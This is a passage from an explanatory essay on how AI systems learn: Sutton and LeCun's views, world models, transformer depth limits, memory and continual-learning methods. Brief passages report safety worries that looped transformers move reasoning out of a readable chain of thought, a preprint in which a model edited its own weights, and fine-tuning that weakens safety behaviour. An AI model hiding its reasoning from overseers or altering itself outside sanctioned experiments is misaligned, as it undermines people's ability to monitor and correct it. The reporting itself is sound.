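The essay's best evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for writing formal proofs that software can check. It started with about 100,000 such proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* reports that the system built around AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. With the help of a geometry program and days of computation, it reached a silver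 medallist's score.

AlphaProof shows how far experience can take a system beyond its human examples. But it began with human data, so it is an awkward example for anyone who thinks that is the wrong starting point. Silver and Sutton's essay is also milder than Sutton's interview. In it, they describe current technology, with suitable algorithms, as a sufficient basis for what they want.

### The big world hypothesis

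In 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. They explain their reasons in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Sutton mentions that he had talked with his hosts that day about investing, so the interview probably includes some salesmanship.

Their central idea is the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. One reason is that the world contains other agents. Two equally large systems can't hold complete models of each other, since each would need room for the other and for everything else it knows. Every agent therefore works with rough approximations. The best approximation depends on where the agent is, and it has to change when the agent moves or its surroundings change. For example, a new employee becomes useful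 by learning the habits of particular colleagues and clients, which no training set could have included.

Sutton therefore calls synthetic data, which AI companies generate to supplement human text, "a big mistake". Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. Engineers who wanted to generate training data for it would first have to understand the problem themselves. When the hosts object that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation, he answers that engineers have to repair the simulation whenever it differs from real driving. He would rather the agent learn its own simulator and correct it.

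The hypothesis is plausible, and it is a strong argument that an agent needs to learn while it works, but it doesn't establish what the agent should know at the start. Sutton says in the interview that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and Javed doesn't object to any amount of pretraining as long as learning continues afterwards. Sutton even credits language models with 20 to 25% of intelligence, though he doesn't explain how he got that figure.

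### Whether text is a useful start

About a week after the interview, Patel replied in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025). He argues that imitation is a form of reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. The mathematics partly bears him out. If the reward is 1 for guessing the token that comes next in the text and 0 otherwise, the average reinforcement learning update is

π(y) × ∇ log π(y)

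where y is the correct token and π(y) is the probability the model gave it. The pretraining update is ∇ log π(y). The two push the weights in the same direction, but at a probability of 2% the pretraining update is 50 times larger, because the text reveals the right token even when the model would hardly ever have guessed it.

However, this doesn't answer Sutton's main point. During pretraining the next token is already fixed, so the model's guess can't influence it. The text can describe the consequences of other people's actions, but the model gets no practice in finding out what its own actions do.

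Patel's better argument is that text gets reinforcement learning started, because a model without pretraining would never get its first reward. He compares human text to fossil fuel, an exhaustible resource that industry needed before anyone could build solar panels. He also points out that AlphaGo, which learned from human games before it played against itself, was already superhuman at Go, though weaker than AlphaZero.

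Sutton grants that starting with human knowledge could work in principle. In practice, he says, researchers who start there get attached to that knowledge and lose to those who rely on methods that improve with more computation, a pattern he described in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". This is a fair observation about the history of AI, but it concerns researchers' habits, and a company that knows about them can devote more of its computing power to learning from experience.

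His description of pretraining is also too narrow, because much text records events that no writer chose. To predict the next entry in a tide table, the output of a program or the result of an experiment, a model has to capture something about tides, programs or chemistry. The claim that unexpected events change nothing is false for an agent in a harness. When the coding agent's test run returned a division by zero on line 12, that result determined what the agent did next. Sutton would answer, correctly, that the weights stayed the same, but then his objection is about how long the change lasts.

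Developers have moved some way in his direction without giving up pretraining. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on building language models, describes in a September 2026 article how they train models to operate a computer. The model receives screenshots of a real operating system, acts with the mouse and keyboard, and gets a reward that depends on whether it completes the task. It therefore learns from the consequences of its actions, but people still choose the tasks, and the learning stops when the company releases the model.

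Patel concedes this last point. He lists the lack of continual learning, the need for enormous amounts of training data and the dependence on human text as real gaps, and he expects that even if language models reach AGI first, their successors will follow Sutton's vision. He and Sutton disagree about whether developers can add continual learning to a language model. Patel suggests letting a model fine-tune itself as one of its tools, but he doesn't know whether that would work. Javed thinks Oak Lab's algorithms could not simply build on an existing model, because a network has to learn how to learn while it acquires its knowledge. If he is right, companies will have to start from scratch, and Sutton's conclusion holds for a technical reason that doesn't depend on his definition of intelligence.

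### LeCun's case for predicting representations

LeCun also wants machines to have a world model they can plan with, but his argument begins with the data. He presented it at length in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. At the end of 2025 he left Meta to found AMI Labs, a company based on the same ideas.

Much of what a child or an animal knows about the physical world comes from sight, touch and movement. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is a finite list, typically of about 100,000 tokens. Listing every possible video frame isn't feasible. Even a tiny image of 64 × 64 pixels in 256 shades of grey has 256⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible versions, a number with almost 10,000 digits.

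A network can instead predict the pixels directly, but it handles uncertainty poorly. Suppose a car at a junction is equally likely to turn left or right. If the network is trained to minimise the squared error in each pixel, its best prediction is the average of the two futures, a faint car on both roads. The network also uses capacity on details that are unpredictable and rarely useful, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. LeCun concludes that a model should predict an abstract description of what comes next and leave out the unpredictable details.

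He calls his design a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding is a vector that represents some input, like the vectors for tokens in a language model. For video, one training step goes as follows.

1. The program takes a short clip and hides large parts of it.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible parts into embeddings.
3. A second encoder, the target encoder, processes the whole clip. The program keeps its embeddings for the hidden parts as the targets.
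4. A predictor network receives the embeddings of the visible parts and the positions of the hidden ones, and it produces a guess at the targets.
5. The program measures the distance between guess and targets, then adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce it.

If both encoders produce the same vector for every clip, the prediction is always perfect but the embeddings carry no information about the clips. Researchers call this collapse. One way to prevent it is to set the target encoder's weights to a slowly moving average of the other encoder's weights, instead of training the target encoder directly. Another is to add a penalty when the embeddings of different clips don't vary enough.

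To plan, the system needs a predictor that also takes an action as input. The system encodes the current camera image and an image of the goal, then uses the predictor to test many sequences of actions. It keeps the sequences whose predicted embeddings end up closest to the goal image's embedding and refines them. The robot carries out the first action, takes a new image, and repeats the search.

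Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025) is the best-known demonstration. Meta pretrained the model on more than a million hours of internet video, then used under 62 hours of recordings from robot arms to train it to predict the effects of actions. It could then control arms in laboratories it had no data from, picking up objects and putting them down with success rates of about 65 to 80%. Planning one action took about 16 seconds, compared with four minutes for a system that generated video. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which LeCun co-wrote, simplified the training. Its model has about 15 million weights and learns simulated control tasks from pixels on a single graphics processor.

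These are good results for the amount of robot data, and they contradict Sutton's offhand remark in the Oak Lab interview that the field has no examples of learning a model and then planning with it. (Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models with self-discovered abstractions.) But the tasks are short, and V-JEPA 2 needed images of intermediate goals for the longer ones. They also cover a far narrower range of work than a language model can do.

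LeCun's premise about continuous data has also weakened since he wrote. Diffusion models generate sharp images and video by starting with random noise and gradually removing it. They can produce either the car that turns left or the one that turns right, without listing every possible video. So a system can model continuous data without a JEPA. LeCun can still argue that generating every pixel is a wasteful way to plan, and the difference between 16 seconds and four minutes supports him.

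V-JEPA 2's encoder and predictor are transformers, so LeCun objects to what language models are trained on and what they are trained to predict, not to the transformer design.

### World models inside language models

Sutton and LeCun both doubt that predicting text produces a world model. Researchers can test this by looking inside a network, which is easiest to do with small, fully known worlds.

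In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer on move lists from the board game Othello. It learned to predict legal moves without being given the board or the rules. The researchers then trained small classifiers that could read the state of each square from the network's internal vectors with high accuracy. When they altered the vectors so that a piece appeared to have changed colour, the model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board. This is strong evidence that the network computed the state of the board and used it to predict moves.

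Vafa, Chen and colleagues got a less favorable result in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan. The models gave valid directions almost every time, but when the researchers reconstructed a street map from those directions, it contained streets that don't exist, including some that passed over other streets. When the researchers forced a few detours, the success rate of a model trained on shortest routes fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds. Models trained on random walks did much better.

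That last comparison supports Sutton. Efficient drivers rarely take wrong turns, so their routes contain little information about what happens after one. An agent that explores makes many wrong turns and sees where they lead. Yet the random-walk models were also transformers that learned by predicting the next token. Their advantage came from more varied data, which developers can provide through reinforcement learning without abandoning the design.

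Both experiments used small models of closed worlds, so we can't infer from them how accurate a commercial model's knowledge of kitchens or companies is. But they do rule out the general claim that next-token prediction can only produce an imitation of speech.

### How much a transformer can compute at once

The mathematical objection applies regardless of the training data. A transformer processes all tokens in parallel within a layer, which makes training on huge collections of text practical, but each layer uses the output of the one before. A model with 100 layers therefore has only 100 sequential steps to compute its next token.

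Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) formalized this in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* by proving that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of a fixed depth can solve it for inputs of any length. The number of gates may grow at most polynomially with the length of the input, and each gate checks whether enough of its inputs are on. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the network have about log n bits of precision for an input of n tokens. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to precision far beyond what real computers use.

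For an example of what falls outside, imagine five cups with a different object under each, and a list of swaps to follow to find where every object ends up. Following the swaps one by one takes as many stages as there are swaps. A parallel method combines neighbouring swaps into pairs, then pairs into groups of four, and so on, which takes about 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of swaps, but a transformer's depth is fixed. Complexity theorists believe, but haven't proved, that no fixed depth is enough. Under similar assumptions, a transformer that answers immediately also can't reliably solve large systems of linear equations or decide whether a set of one-way streets connects two places.

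The example also shows that the theorem may matter little for inputs of ordinary size. A model with 100 layers has room for 20 rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that the limit applies to sufficiently large inputs and doesn't stop a transformer from solving small cases. The limit matters more for problems such as linear equations, for which nobody knows a parallel shortcut this good.

The theorem also doesn't cover models that take their own output as input, as reasoning models do. When the chain of thought contains a line such as "after swap 37, the coin is under cup 4", the next token's computation can start from there. A thousand such lines give a 100-layer model up to 100,000 layer computations in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this adds to what transformers can compute in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023).

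| Written steps for an input of length n | Steps at n = 1,000, ignoring constant factors | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| log n | about 10 | At most problems that need very little memory (logarithmic in n) |
| n | 1,000 | The cup problem and everything else that a machine with a fixed number of states can do |
| Any polynomial in n | 1,000,000 for n² | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

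In their proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, writing one token per step. Each token records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. The transformer reads the tape at the current position by using attention to look up what the machine last wrote there.

This result assumes idealised attention and small changes to the standard design. It shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Length is also a practical problem, because a method that takes n² steps on 1,000 items would need about a million tokens, and Astra's output limit is 128,000. Still, the result rules out the claim that the transformer design makes sequential reasoning impossible. Silver and Sutton accept this, and describe a language model that writes into its own context as a universal computer. They only doubt that human language is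 the most efficient medium for thought.

### Looped transformers

A model can also get more sequential computation by running its layers several times before it produces a token, a design called a looped transformer or recurrent depth. Raschka's example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs its full stack of 22 layers twice, which gives it 44 layer computations with the weights of 22. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, for 192 layer computations.

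Looping reduces the memory needed for weights, but the second pass takes as much computation as 22 additional layers would. Looping seems to help with reasoning more than with knowledge. In experiments that Raschka summarises, reusing layers barely changed how much a model could memorise but improved its multi-step mathematics. *SMELT* (2026) compared looped and ordinary models that used about the same computation per token, and estimated that looping reduces the training compute needed to reach a given loss by 6.8 to 18%.

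A fixed number of loops doesn't remove the formal limit, because the total depth is still fixed. The number of loops would have to grow with the length of the input. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that growth in proportion to log n is enough for the cup problem, as the pairing method suggests.

It is unconfirmed whether Astra uses looping. The Information, a technology news site, reported that it does shortly before the model's release, and Kahn (2026) repeated the claim as fact in Fortune, in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers responded that the company had limited its use of the technique, which would amount to an admission. But Raschka quotes a vaguer statement from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the depth of computation in Astra is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".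 This could equally describe a model with more layers and no looping. Raschka considers looping highly likely, but attributes most of Astra's improvement to better data and training.

Kahn's sources worry that looping moves reasoning from readable text into vectors that nobody can interpret. Raschka replies that any additional layer does the same, and that a looped model can still write out a chain of thought. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra does at most about twice as much sequential computation per token as a model from 2023, and it still depends on its written chain of thought for long problems.

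## What do these systems remember, and can they learn after training?

Suppose an accountant asks an AI assistant for a chart of first-quarter sales. The assistant plots January to March, and she tells it that her company's financial year starts in April, so the first quarter runs from April to June. A new colleague would need to hear this once or twice and would then get it right for years. The correction doesn't change the assistant's weights, so its next chart depends on where the surrounding software stored what she said.

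| Place | Capacity | How long it lasts | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | About a million tokens in Astra | Until the session ends or the window fills | Each new token attends to everything before it | The model overlooks a detail in a long text |
| Preserved reasoning | Shares the context window | As long as the harness passes it on | Uses up space in the window | The harness drops it between steps |
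| Compacted history | Much shorter than what it replaces | Across several windows | Loss of detail | The summary omits a reason or an exception |
| Notes and databases | Practically unlimited | Until somebody deletes them | A search before each task | The search misses the note or finds an outdated one |
| Weights | Billions of numbers, shared by everything the model can do | Until the next version of the model | A training run | New learning damages old abilities |

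### The correction a month later

While the conversation stays open, the correction is part of the model's input, so the next chart will almost certainly be right. The model becomes less reliable at applying the correction as spreadsheets fill the session. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), accuracy can drop sharply depending on how long the text is and where the relevant passage appears, even when the text fits within the supported window. A month later, the accountant has probably opened a new session, which doesn't include her correction.

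The model may also have worked out, in its chain of thought, that last week's board report contains the same mistake. Some harnesses pass this reasoning to the next step, while others keep only the messages and tool results, so the model has to work it out again. Keeping the reasoning can change Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. But the reasoning is rarely kept after the task ends, so it won't help with next month's chart.

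Compaction can preserve the correction for longer if the summary includes it. But the summary might record only that the user wants quarterly sales charts, or it might keep the April rule and lose an exception, such as the American subsidiary reporting by calendar year. Once the original text is gone, the model can't detect the omission.

A note stored outside the model has the best chance of lasting the month. If the harness loads a short file of standing instructions at the start of every session, the model will see the April rule each time. With thousands of notes, the harness has to search for the relevant ones. A request for "Q1 sales" will probably bring up the note about Q1, but a request to compare the spring with the plan may not. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls this functional forgetting, where the record still exists but ranks too low in the search for the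 agent to use it. If the company later switches to the calendar year, the store may hold two contradictory notes.

The assistant could also save a small program that assigns each month to the right quarter. The model then only has to call the program, which applies the rule every time. Corrections that can be written as code are therefore among the easiest to make permanent.

If training put the rule into the weights, the model could apply it without a reminder. But OpenAI can't do this in the weights that all its customers share, because the model would then use April as the start of other companies' first quarters too. OpenAI would need separate weights for each customer, at least for the part that changes.

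### Learning on the job

Unlike the April rule, much of what people learn at work doesn't fit in one sentence. This is central to Patel's case in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He spent over a hundred hours building tools that used language models to clean up podcast transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He rated the results five out of ten and complained mainly that he couldn't improve them by giving feedback, as he could with an employee.

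He argues that employees become valuable by building up context, examining their own failures and picking up many small improvements. A model starts each session with the same abilities, and a longer prompt is a poor replacement for practice. So even a model that can do most of the subtasks in a job can't do the job as an employee would. He estimated that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have disappeared.

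Patel compares prompting to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. One student tries to play, fails, and leaves. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads this and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. This wouldn't work, however good the instructions were.

The analogy understates what a language model can do. Unlike the next student, who is a beginner, a model starts each session already able to write, program and read accounts, so its notes only have to cover what is particular to this employer. The April rule is easy to write down. A video editor's sense of when an interview starts to drag is much harder, because the editor may never have put it into words.

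Patel's experience supports the harder case. When he rewrote a model's bad paragraph and showed it the result, its suggestions for the next paragraph improved, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, would often undo an optimisation he had worked out with it, because the summary of their session left out the reason for it.

### Does a long context hide a missing ability?

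Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, think developers are covering up a gap in memory. Their framework treats long-term memory storage as a separate ability, on which GPT-5 scored zero. One of its tests is whether a system can consistently apply a user's rules, preferences and corrections over time without being prompted. The accountant's request a month later is an example.

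"A Definition of AGI" calls it a "capability contortion" when a strong ability compensates for a weak one. For example, a long context window lets a model use working memory in place of long-term storage. Developers can load a whole codebase into the window, but this is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and doesn't scale to weeks of accumulated work. Retrieval, in which software searches a database and adds what it finds to the prompt, hides both the model's unreliable recall of its training data and its lack of a private memory that grows with experience.

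In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Khoja, who worked on the framework, and Hiscott make the same case and suggest lasting weight updates as a possible remedy. They think this needs a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models, but not a new paradigm. They expect ordinary engineering to fix most of the other gaps.

But people also use written records to support their memory. An accountant who relies on a diary and a filing cabinet doesn't lack a memory, and we would let her use them when judging her work. If an assistant with good notes applied the April rule as reliably and quickly as a colleague, and also noticed when it didn't apply, it would be hard to say what was missing. Hendrycks and colleagues make a stronger argument when they point to cost and to cases where nobody thinks to search. A colleague asked to "compare the spring with the plan" knows which quarter that means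 without looking it up.

### The case for context and notes

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the opposing view in a February 2026 interview with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He thinks broad pretraining, RL and learning in the context window may together be enough to produce what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, and that they will get most of the way there in any case. He says in-context learning is like human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". A model can take in about a million words at once, which a person would need days or weeks to read.

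Amodei's best evidence is programming. A new employee may need six months to understand a codebase, while a model reads it into its context and starts work. Amodei says the model's unfamiliarity with the code is not one of the main complaints he sees about Claude Code. Patel replies that programming is a special case, because the codebase serves as an external memory and few jobs have anything like it.

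Both have a point. Office work leaves a lot of text in emails, ledgers and old reports, and a model can read all of it in minutes. This text usually shows what people decided, but not always why, and hardly ever what an experienced person would have noticed but left unsaid. A model that watches the work for months could write down more of this itself, if it has room to store it.

If a job produces 30,000 tokens of relevant text a day, Astra's input limit of 922,000 tokens covers about 31 working days. Six months of work, or 125 days, would take 3.75 million tokens. Amodei considers longer contexts an engineering problem, in which developers have to train on longer texts and then find enough memory to store the keys and values. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B stores about 131 kilobytes per token at the usual precision, so 3.75 million tokens would need about 490 gigabytes for a single user,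 while the model's weights take up only 16 gigabytes. Newer designs often store less per token, but every session still needs memory for its keys and values.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* also argues that an agent can learn without any change to its model. It proposes using feedback to update the agent's stored notes and skills and, more slowly, the rules for managing them. This goes well beyond the usual practice of searching old text and pasting it into the prompt. However, the paper's curves illustrating how memory scales are synthetic, so they aren't evidence that the proposal works.

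Patel pressed the disagreement further in a December 2025 essay, quoted in a forum thread as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies buy RL environments that train models to use a browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't imminent if they won't. Amodei answers that the environments are meant to provide variety. GPT-1 learned mostly from fiction and generalised poorly, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and generalised much better, and he expects broader RL to have the same effect.

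Patel's dilemma also leaves out how people usually learn their jobs. Employers prefer people who already know Excel and expect them to learn the company's habits after they start. A model could likewise get general skills from training and learn the company's habits from context and notes.

Their forecasts differ less than their arguments do. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. In the December essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, he expected companies to release something they call continual learning in 2026, but thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. Amodei saw a good chance of solving continual learning by early 2028. He guessed that within one to three years an AI could match a video editor who had worked for Patel for six months.

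### Why developers don't just keep training

Training a model on a correction can make the correction permanent, but it can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which learning new material destroys older abilities because the old and new abilities use the same weights.

Training a model on a new example can spoil its answer to an old one, even in a model with only two weights. Suppose the model's answer is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it has learned to answer 2 for the input (1, 1), with both weights at 1. It is then trained only on a new example, the input (1, 0) with the answer 3. Only w₁ affects this answer, so training raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1. The model now answers 4 to the old input. Weights of 3 and −1 would get both right, but training on the new example alone wouldn't change w₂.

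If the program keeps mixing in the old example, a method called replay, it will find the weights that solve both. Other remedies penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, restrict updates to directions that interfere less with old tasks, or give each task its own part of the network. All of these methods trade off keeping old knowledge (stability) against taking in new knowledge (plasticity).

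*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence on forgetting in language models. As developers fine-tune a model on one set of instructions after another, its domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension get worse. In one study of models with 1 to 7 billion weights, the larger ones forgot more. Later training can also weaken a model's safety behaviour.

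Catastrophic forgetting is less severe than its name suggests. Some apparent forgetting is recoverable because the knowledge is still in the weights and the model has only stopped responding in the right way. Replay, which mixes a small share of the original data into the new training data, let models with up to 10 billion weights learn new collections of text with almost no forgetting. RL also tends to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, and Cheng and colleagues found the same in their experiments. This is probably because the model learns from its own attempts in RL, so each update stays close to what it already does.

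These remedies suit a developer who updates a model every few months and has the old training data. They are harder to apply when the model has to learn from a single sentence an accountant gives it between updates.

### Losing the ability to learn

Apart from forgetting old tasks, a network can also become worse at learning new ones. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this loss of plasticity in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024). They trained an image classifier on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart. The tasks were about equally hard, so a network that could still learn well should have done as well on the last as on the first. In one setting with ordinary training, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a simple linear model achieves.

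Part of the explanation is that over time many units in the network always output zero, or duplicate what others do, and some weights grow very large. A freshly initialised network doesn't have these problems. The researchers' solution, continual backpropagation, therefore keeps reinitialising a few units while ordinary training continues. To choose them, it tracks

utility of a unit = running average of |its output| × the sum of |its outgoing weights|

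A unit has low utility if it is usually inactive or its output hardly affects the next layer. Every so often, the algorithm takes one of the least useful units, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The new unit therefore doesn't affect the network's output until training changes those outgoing weights. The algorithm protects new units from replacement for a while so that they have time to become useful. With this method, the networks kept learning new tasks without the decline.

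The experiment measured how well the networks learned each new task, and continual backpropagation does little to preserve what they learned from earlier ones. The networks were also tiny compared with language models, which are pretrained once on a huge, varied dataset rather than trained on thousands of separate tasks. It is unclear whether a large pretrained model would lose plasticity over years of daily updates, because nobody has published such a run.

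### Training on the text it is reading

Test-time training updates some of the weights while the model is in use. The program repeats the pretraining exercise on the user's own document.

The method in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), by Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, works like this.

1. The model reads about 1,000 tokens and predicts each one from those before it. Its attention reaches back only about 8,000 tokens, so it can't look up anything earlier.
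2. The program calculates the average loss over the 1,000 tokens and moves some of the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it.
3. The model reads the next 1,000 tokens with the updated weights.

In symbols, the i-th update is

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η × average of ∇ℓₜ(Wᵢ₋₁) over the batch

where ℓₜ is the loss on token t and η is the size of the step. A text of 128,000 tokens leads to about 128 updates. By the end, information from the first pages can affect the model's predictions only through the changed weights.

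To limit forgetting, the updates change only the small networks that process each vector separately, and only in the last quarter of the layers. Each of those layers also has a second small network that stays frozen to help preserve pretrained knowledge.

A standard model does badly at this because pretraining trained its weights to be used unchanged. Tandon and colleagues therefore trained the starting weights W₀ to give the lowest loss after the updates, a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn. In a toy version of the experiment with attention removed, the updates helped only slightly when the starting weights had not been trained this way. When they had, the model predicted almost as well as one with full attention.

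They then trained models with 3 billion weights on 164 billion tokens. At 128,000 tokens of context, their model had a slightly lower loss than a transformer with full attention and ran 2.7 times faster. Two efficient alternatives to attention, Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, performed worse relative to the transformer as the context grew.

This method is impressive for reading long documents, but it would handle a correction less well. The accountant's sentence is perhaps 15 tokens long, so it contributes 1.5% of one update out of 128, and nothing in the loss marks it as more important than the text around it. Tandon and colleagues compare their method to remembering the ideas of a lecture years later but not its first word, whereas the accountant needs the system to remember the exact rule.

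In June 2026, Ouyang, Cai and Hu adapted the idea to models that other companies had already released, in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*. For each token of the prompt, their method treats the activity inside a small network as a key and the model's internal state at the next token as the value, then adjusts the network's weights so that the key retrieves the value. When the model is in use, the method does this in one calculation over at most the last 8,192 tokens of the prompt, with a penalty on large changes. The models need some extra training before they can use these updates.

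They tested four models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights on RULER, a set of artificial tasks such as finding facts in long texts. On average, scores were 2.9 to 4.1 points higher than those of the released models for contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. On LongBench-v2, which has questions about real long documents, the gains were 5.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.7 for Mistral 7B. An earlier method of this type did not improve RULER scores under the same conditions.

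However, the program restores the original weights after every example, so the method helps a model use the text in front of it but carries nothing over to the next session. Keeping the changes would be the next step, but that brings back the problem of forgetting. *Latent Context Compilation* (2026) warns that training a particular text into the weights often damages a model's general ability to follow instructions and makes switching between texts inefficient.

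Updating all the weights even once takes a lot of computation. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) calculates that one full update on a long context takes as much computation as generating 1.2 times the number of tokens in that context, or about 120,000 tokens for a context of 100,000. The update also invalidates the stored keys and values, so the program has to recompute them. The paper's method takes less computation and changes only the weights that produce queries, so the stored keys and values remain valid.

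### Changing only a few weights

If models forget because all their knowledge shares the same weights, developers can try to store new knowledge separately. A popular method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a table of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, the addition might be the product of a 4,096 × 8 table and an 8 × 4,096 table, which together have about 65,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. But the addition affects every input, so it can still cause forgetting.

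*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) goes further. It uses models with memory layers, which contain a very large number of slots and use only a few of them for any token. To teach the model a new fact, the program updates only the slots that the fact activates strongly and that the pretraining data rarely uses. One way to score slots comes from search engines:

score of a slot = its share of the accesses on the new data × log((N + 1) / (n + 1))

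where N is the number of batches of ordinary text in a sample and n the number of those batches that use the slot. Take a slot with 10% of the accesses that also appears in 900 of 1,000 ordinary batches. With natural logarithms, it scores about 0.01. A slot with only 5% of the accesses, which appears in just one ordinary batch, scores about 0.31. The program updates the second slot and leaves the first alone, because so much else depends on it.

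The researchers taught models new facts and then tested them on NaturalQuestions, a set of general questions. For the same amount of new learning, scores fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning of all weights, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse updates. A model that scored 50 before would drop to 5.5, 14.5 and 44.5, respectively.

An 11% loss is small for one round, but such losses could add up in a system that learns every week. If each round removed 11% of what was left, about 31% would remain after ten rounds. Later rounds may well do less damage, but a test over a long sequence of rounds would be more informative than a single comparison.

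The original method needed a model with memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to ordinary pretrained transformers and compares two ways of choosing which memory slots to update, the search-engine score and a score based on how far slot use departs from its usual distribution. In its tests on trivia questions, models trained with sparse updates learned quickly and forgot little, while fully fine-tuned models learned less and became much worse at school mathematics. The newer score helped models keep old knowledge when the signal to learn something new was weak.

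Better training material can also help models learn about new events. In November 2026 Inc. Russia reported on Synapse, a method from Georgia Tech in which one language model writes news articles, questions, and right and wrong answers about an event, and another model trains on them. The researchers invented 41 scenarios set between 2030 and 2035, so the answers couldn't have been in the model's original training data. Gemma 3 answered 79.1% of questions correctly with Synapse and 53.7% with one of the best alternatives. Llama 3.1 scored 73.7% with Synapse and 63.3% with the alternative. The advantage was greatest on questions that connected several events. For exact figures, such as the wind speed of a fictional hurricane, searching a database still worked better.

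In the accountant's case, such a method could generate examples that depend on the company's financial year, such as working out which months are in the third quarter, when the annual report is due, or how spring results compare with the plan. Training on these examples could teach the model the rule's consequences as well as its wording. Teaching the model that one sentence would still take a training run, and the developer would have to check that the model's answers about other companies' quarters hadn't changed.

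The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a preprint of 16 November in which a model with 27 billion weights edited them directly. The model was given its weights, a set of graded answers to practice problems and a Python workspace without training tools. Its best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But eight reported sessions produced only three submitted edits, and smaller models either made no edit or broke themselves. Every session also began from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate. In an earlier experiment by MIT researchers, the frontier model GPT-6 Astra edited a small model rather than itself. Changing 0.016% of the small model's weights raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%.

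No public result shows any of these methods making lasting updates to a model of Astra's class. The largest model in the test-time training experiments has 8 billion weights.

### Learning what to write down

Developers can train a model in advance to keep better notes, even if its weights stay fixed during use. Most harnesses either follow fixed rules, such as saving a summary every so often, or prompt the model to choose what to save. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls the first a prescribed policy and the second a deliberative one. A learned policy is trained with RL, using a reward that depends on whether the notes were useful later.

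Memory-R1, which Yan and colleagues published in August 2025, is an early example. After each piece of conversation, a model called the memory manager reads related notes, then adds a note, updates one, deletes one, or does nothing. A second model later uses the notes to answer questions, and the manager's choice is rewarded if the answer is right. Memory-R1 uses the same algorithms as training on mathematics, including GRPO.

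In one of the paper's examples, a user mentions adopting a dog called Buddy, and later a second dog called Scout. An untrained manager treats this as a contradiction, deletes the note about Buddy and adds one about Scout. The trained manager updates the note to include both dogs. A manager could likewise delete the April rule if it mistook the exception for the American subsidiary for a replacement.

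Memory-R1 was trained on only 152 questions. The first version of the paper reports that on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations between two people, a model acting as judge accepted about 63% of answers with Memory-R1 and 46% with Mem0, a well-known memory system. Both used Llama 3.1 8B, so this too is a result for a small model.

Memory is harder to train with RL over longer periods. If a note written in March prevents a mistake in June, the reward arrives after thousands of other actions, and the training algorithm has to identify which actions led to it. Short benchmarks avoid this problem because the questions come soon after the conversation.

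### Testing memory

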